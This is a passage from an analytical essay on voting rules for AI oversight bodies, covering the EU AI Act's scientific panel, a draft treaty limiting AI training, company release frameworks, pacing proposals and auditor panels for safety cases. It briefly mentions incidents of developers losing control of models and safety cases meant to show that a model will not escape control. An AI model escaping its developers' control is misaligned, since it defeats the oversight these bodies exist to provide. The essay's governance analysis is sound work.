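The complaint matters whether or not it was fair, because an official who chooses the panel's evidence can steer the panel without overruling it. Members who all hear the same one-sided briefing share its errors, and their votes look like independent support for what the official already wanted. Readers can't tell from the 12 to 6 count whether this happened or members honestly changed their minds. A board could guard against this by choosing some of its own speakers.

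Twelve of eighteen votes is exactly two thirds, so the board would still have cleared Fouchier's paper if it had needed a two-thirds majority to lift a restriction, but not if it had needed three quarters, or fourteen votes.

### Is an override a failure?

An official who overrides a panel can improve on its verdict by correcting a quota that is too high, though people often treat an override as a sign that the panel or the official has gone wrong. Suppose a panel of nine needs six votes to recommend intervening, a missed alarm is 100 times as bad as a false one, and intervention is needed in 5% of cases. If the official always follows the recommendation, the harm in 10,000 cases equals that of 4,311 false alarms. If the official also intervenes on four or five votes, the harm falls to that of 967 false alarms.

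These overrides would look bad in hindsight, because 784 of the 826 would turn out to involve no danger. A newspaper could truthfully report that the official had ignored the experts and been wrong 95% of the time. The overrides are still worthwhile because each of the other 42 or so cases is 100 times as important.

If an official instead ignores the panel's votes and relies on their own judgement, and that judgement is right 80% of the time, the harm is 11,900 units, about ten times as much as under a simple majority of the panel. An official as able as any member can still be wrong to prefer their own opinion to those of the nine members.

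The size of the majority an official should overrule depends on what the official knows. By the log-odds rule, an official who is right 95% of the time counts for about two members who are right 80% of the time. Each vote the panel falls short of the best quota shifts the balance by two, because a vote for firing becomes a vote against. Such an official can therefore reasonably overrule a panel that is one vote short, but usually not one that is two short. Secret intelligence or test results that the panel has not seen could justify overruling a larger majority. If there is time, the official should show the panel this evidence and ask it to vote again.

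The direction of overrides is more informative than their number. If an official overrules the panel in both directions about equally often, the official may have separate evidence or may be erratic, and we can tell which only from the outcomes. If nearly all the overrides go one way, the official probably weighs the errors differently from the panel, or the quota is wrong. Changing the quota openly is then better than relying on the official to correct for it, because the next official may not.

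An official who never overrules the panel may be getting good advice, or the members may have learned what the official will accept and stopped recommending anything else.

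## Voting rules in bodies that oversee AI

EU law sets voting rules for a scientific panel of 60 independent AI experts. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, an alert can warn that a model poses an identifiable risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The panel only advises, and the AI Office decides whether to act.

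### Three steps with three quotas

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires more support for more serious steps.

| Step | Members needed, of 60 | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a public hearing to gather evidence | 3 | The panel's chair |
| Ask for information from an AI company | 20 (one third) | The AI Office |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 (simple majority) | The AI Office |

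Under the regulation, an alert needs a majority because of its possible consequences for the company. A needless request for documents does less harm than a needless alert, so a lower quota for requests makes sense. If the 60 members were right 80% of the time and erred independently, either quota would produce very few errors. With the correlation of 0.6 used earlier for shared errors, a quota of one third would miss about 7% of dangers and lead to needless requests in 24% of harmless cases. With a simple majority, both error rates would be about 14%.

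Under Article 15, a request for a company's documents must come from a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a particular task, even if twenty members are concerned. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it must give reasons if it refuses.

If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may see what the company sends. When the panel later votes on an alert, at most three of its 60 members may have read the most important evidence. If everyone else follows the majority of those three, the panel is only as accurate as a committee of three. If each of the three is right 80% of the time, the panel's rate for each kind of error is about 10%. Confidentiality is a good reason to limit access, but the limit removes much of the benefit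 of having 60 experts.

The regulation also gives members little reason to start an alert. They can prepare one on their own initiative at any time, but the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

### Absent members and silent members

An alert needs 31 votes, no matter how many of the 60 members take part. If 40 members vote, 31 votes is 78% of those cast. The table shows how often the panel would miss a real danger at different levels of participation.

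| Members voting | Share of votes needed | Missed alarms, independent | Missed alarms, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52% | Almost none | 14% |
| 50 | 62% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 45 | 69% | 2.5% | 24% |
| 40 | 78% | 27% | 31% |
| 35 | 89% | 86% | 44% |
| 30 | Impossible | 100% | 100% |

Most members have other full-time jobs, so a turnout of 40 wouldn't be surprising for an urgent vote. The regulation lets the Commission replace members who leave, but that doesn't help when members are too busy to vote.

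A silence procedure could reverse this effect, because members who don't reply to a proposal by its deadline count as agreeing. Article 8 requires the panel's rules of procedure to cover voting by silence, but doesn't specify whether the panel can use it for alerts or how many objections would block an alert.

Suppose silence counted towards the 31 votes and 20 members didn't reply. The alert would then need the support of only 11 of the other 40. If members judged independently, the panel would miss almost no dangers but raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases. If the same 20 members failed to vote under the ordinary rule, the panel would miss 27% of dangers and raise almost no false alarms. If instead a single objection could stop an alert from passing by silence, every member would have a veto over this route, and supporters would need an ordinary vote.

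The rules of procedure matter about as much as the quota. The panel adopts them by simple majority, but only if its secretariat proposes them and agrees to them. The AI Office runs that secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre. The AI Office also receives the panel's alerts, so it can influence how the panel may issue them and block a procedure it opposes.

The panel's rules of procedure must be public. The European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, shows neither these rules nor any alert, but it records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The lack of an alert on the page is weak evidence that the panel has issued none. The regulation requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, with exceptions for confidential matters, but doesn't mention alerts by name.

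### Two weeks to act or close

Once the AI Office has a complete alert, Article 19 gives it two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to take measures such as withdrawing the model. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert.

The deadline limits how long the Office can leave an alert undecided, but the limit is weak. The Office can ask for more information at any time before deciding, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the information arrives. Article 19 doesn't limit how often the Office can do this, and the regulation sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead if the council runs out of time, whereas an AI Office that runs out of time has taken no action.

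The AI Office must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before it acts on an alert, but the European Commission's regulation doesn't require it to inform the Board when it closes one. Nor does the Office have to give the panel its reasons for closing an alert, although it must give reasons for refusing a mere request for information. A short written explanation for every closed alert would let the panel see whether the Office had better evidence or weighed the two errors differently.

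The Office can also investigate a model without an alert, so it doesn't have to wait for 31 experts. An alert mainly forces the Office to make a decision it could otherwise have postponed.

### A treaty governed by two countries

If a body has two members and they disagree, the default can also determine whether AI development stops or continues. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop countries from developing AI much more capable than humans until they know how to do it safely. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction if built with today's methods.

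The treaty would ban new AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions.

| Decision | Who must agree | If they don't |
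|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit on training permanently | Both countries | The old limit stays |
| Approve a training run between the two limits | An inspector from each country | The run doesn't start |
| Change a limit in an emergency | The Director-General | The old limit stays |
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Both countries | The old limit returns |
| Approve a challenge inspection | Both countries | There is no inspection |

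In the first two rows, disagreement keeps AI development restricted. An inspector can block a training run by refusing to approve it. If two inspectors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they approve 4% of dangerous runs but block 36% of harmless ones.

In the last two rows, the same consensus requirement works against safety. If the two countries judged inspection requests with the same accuracy, they would refuse 36% of justified inspections and allow only 4% of needless ones. Even these figures assume that both countries judge honestly, and a country hiding a training run won't. Under Article III of the current draft, that country could refuse an inspection of its own site.

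Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their draft lacks both the convention's default in favour of inspecting and its ban on the accused state voting. The draft partly compensates by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering. If an inspection were refused, the other country could still gather information this way, and it might also learn a good deal from the refusal.

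The Director-General's emergency power to act before the two governments agree is meant for cases in which waiting would be a security risk. But a country that opposes a tighter limit only has to withhold its agreement for 30 days. It may not have to wait that long, because the draft also gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions and doesn't make clear whether that veto applies during the 30 days. The Director-General serves a four-year term and needs the council's agreement to serve a second. Because either country could refuse, a Director-General who wants to stay has a reason not to offend either one.

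A fixed limit also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow models that used to take 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on training methods. If methods improved anyway, both countries would have to agree to a lower limit to keep the treaty as strict as before.

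An advantage of a small council is that fewer parties have to agree to each change, which Scher and colleagues argue makes a treaty easier to adjust. Their argument fits Tsebelis's theory of veto players. The drawback is that countries outside the council would accept the limits without a vote on them. The council could invite them to its debates, but it would choose whom to invite.

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their own proposal. It would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and imposing costs on companies and markets. It could also create openings for authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the will to sign such a treaty.

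In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He and those who favor a halt disagree about how much worse a missed alarm is than a false one. If a needless halt could hand decisive power to a dictatorship, false alarms are very harmful too, and the case for letting either side block everything is weaker.

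### Who decides whether a company releases a model

The company that built a model still usually decides whether to release it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, some developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical skills make and use weapons of mass destruction. Somebody then has to judge whether a model has such a capability and whether the safeguards are good enough.

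Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The board of directors can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 relied on review by internal governance councils. None of these frameworks specifies how many votes a decision requires.

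A company may not need a quota if one person decides, but that person still needs to know how the advisory group split. If two people share the decision, the framework should include a rule for when they disagree.

A board's power to reverse a release also depends on timing. OpenAI can withdraw a model that people use through its servers, although it can't undo what they have already done with it. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies, so a board's right to reverse the decision is useful only before the release.

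These arrangements can change quickly. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a new framework for managing the safety of its models throughout their life cycle, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). OpenAI's earlier division of roles may therefore no longer apply.

In February 2026, Anthropic moved away from a policy that worked like a binary trigger. Under the old policy, the company was supposed to pause if a model reached a specified level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. The new policy relies more on regular risk reports and an overall judgement of the danger.

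The old trigger made it easier for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had kept its commitment. But someone still had to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and test results near a threshold are often unclear. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on a model that Anthropic released that month, Mowshowitz thought the release was right but that the company's process for making such decisions "is breaking down".

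An overall judgement is harder to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's first risk report on the danger of AI automating research. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An outside reviewer with this kind of access can catch errors of reasoning, but if the company's own tests are misleading, they may mislead the reviewer too.

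### Proposals for slowing AI development

In 2026, many people in the industry began to argue for "pacing" AI, or controlling how fast it develops instead of stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that no one knew how this would work. Voting rules are a large part of the missing detail.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement names no body to decide when to slow down and no rule for deciding. Leaving these out is reasonable in a request to build tools, and probably made it easier for so many people to sign.

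In an essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model until at least January. InfoQ reported that OpenAI's leaders proposed two industry-wide safety principles hours after the essay appeared. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarized their view as a call for companies to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, counted Google DeepMind among those who called for strict limits that day.

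Amodei's principles would let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes the proposal's call for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. That wording does not specify whether one official or a commission would decide, how many votes it would take, or whether training could continue in the meantime. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks using it will inevitably involve contested judgements, because nobody can yet assess these risks well.

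The speed limit requires fewer judgements. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend that period. The restriction applies by default, so the agency has to act only to extend it. Even if the agency had a board that often deadlocked, the limit would last at least 60 days.

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too little and imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a dangerous level. Even then, the waiting periods would add at most 84 days. Lifland estimated the effects with a model of AI progress:

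| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks |

He also estimated that delaying one main training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. His estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and the waiting periods would have to apply for as long as rapid progress lasts. The estimates still suggest that an agency's power to extend the waiting period could matter more than its initial length.

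A voluntary slowdown has an unwritten unanimity rule if each company will slow down only while its rivals do, because any one of them can end the agreement by speeding up. If four companies each had a 90% chance of keeping to it and decided independently, the chance that all four did so would be about 66%. The same arithmetic applies to the unilateralist's curse, and it is a reason to prefer a law that binds all the companies.

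The US has been slow to create a panel that votes on whether an AI model is too dangerous. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. California already has a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It relies on disclosure and penalties and does not create a voting panel.

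A federal law could leave room for such a panel at state level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. If several states could each block a model, the strictest would in effect decide for any company that wanted to sell it everywhere. This would block more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI. For example, if large companies helped choose the experts on a licensing board, the board might treat those companies' rivals more strictly.

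### Letting citizens weigh the harms

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the pace of AI development should be set by a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the race to build AI to a "stag hunt", a game in which all players do best by cooperating but each gives up if they expect others to leave. They argue that companies and governments would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same, so they need a way to check on each other and a witness they all believe. In their view, evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

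Independence doesn't make ordinary citizens good at judging whether a particular model can, say, break into a power grid. They are better placed to decide how much worse a missed danger is than a needless delay, and experts have no special authority on that question. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a similar division of labour. An assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately, but leave the urgent decisions to the officials.

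Suppose such an assembly voted on the cost ratio, and an expert panel then voted only on the danger. Under simple majority, the assembly would choose the median of its members' preferred ratios. Members could disagree widely and the experts would still know what quota to use, because any ratio from 76 to about 1,200 gives a panel of nine the same quota of four votes.

The assembly's voting rule would then affect the experts' quota. If adopting a higher ratio required two thirds of the assembly, just over a third could keep the ratio low and the experts' quota high. An assembly that set this rule to avoid changing its mind too easily might therefore be less cautious about the danger.

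### When a measurement can replace a vote

Some proposals try to avoid votes by relying on a numerical measure. On 22 November, InfoQ reported, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure of AI capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores indicating better prediction.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. Companies would publish how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on research into new capabilities, and the limit would force it to move much of this to serving customers or to safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay a rapid acceleration of AI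 progress by about a year.

Unlike a panel's decision, a measurement doesn't depend on who is in the room, can be used when members are absent, and can't be changed by lobbying on the day. But each of these limits still involves human judgement.

| Limit | What people can measure | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on operations used in training | The number of operations | Which limit is safe as methods improve |
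| Cap on computing power for research | The share of computing power | Which research makes AI more capable |
| Waiting period | Days since training ended | Whether a model is significantly more capable |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text | Which score signals danger |
| Safety case | Results of individual tests | Whether the whole argument is convincing |

The last row leaves the most to judgement. In a safety case, a company argues that its model won't cause harm or escape control, and development has to stop if outside auditors aren't convinced. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors to approve dangerous models anyway, under pressure to let development continue. He also thinks blocking deployment comes too late,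 since others could steal a company's discoveries before it deploys anything.

The default alone can't prevent the first problem. Suppose a model may go ahead only if at least five of nine auditors find its safety case convincing. If each auditor wrongly accepts the case for a dangerous model 20% of the time, the panel approves 2% of such models. If pressure raises each auditor's error rate to 60%, the panel approves 73%, even though the burden of proof is still on the company.

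A measurement that triggers a limit automatically would be less vulnerable to that pressure, but it can misclassify models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but they limit the number of operations used to train it because nobody can reliably predict those capabilities before training. A developer who finds a more efficient method can then build a dangerous model below the limit, while a large but harmless model may exceed it.

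The best arrangement may use both a measurement and a panel. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the nine-member panel's errors. As before, 5% of cases are dangerous and a missed alarm is 100 times as bad as a false one. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, with total harm measured in false alarms.

| Arrangement | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total harm |
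|---|---|---|---|
| The test decides alone | 2,850 | 50 | 7,850 |
| The panel votes only on flagged models, with a quota of four | 244 | 51 | 5,382 |
| The panel votes on every model, with a quota of four | 814 | 1.5 | 967 |
| The quota is four for flagged models and five for others | 374 | 2.4 | 610 |

A panel that considers only flagged models wastes most of its ability, because it never sees the 50 dangerous ones that the test missed. The last arrangement instead uses the test result as evidence. A flag triples the odds that a model is dangerous, since dangerous models are three times as likely to get one, and passing divides the odds by seven. The panel therefore needs fewer votes to act on a flagged model but can still act on one that passed. If reviewing every model takes too much time, the panel could review all the flagged ones and let a few members call for a vote on any other.

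EU law partly follows this approach. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is capable enough to pose systemic risks, and the scientific panel can also send an alert about a model below that threshold. But the panel needs 31 votes to send an alert whether the model is above or below the threshold.
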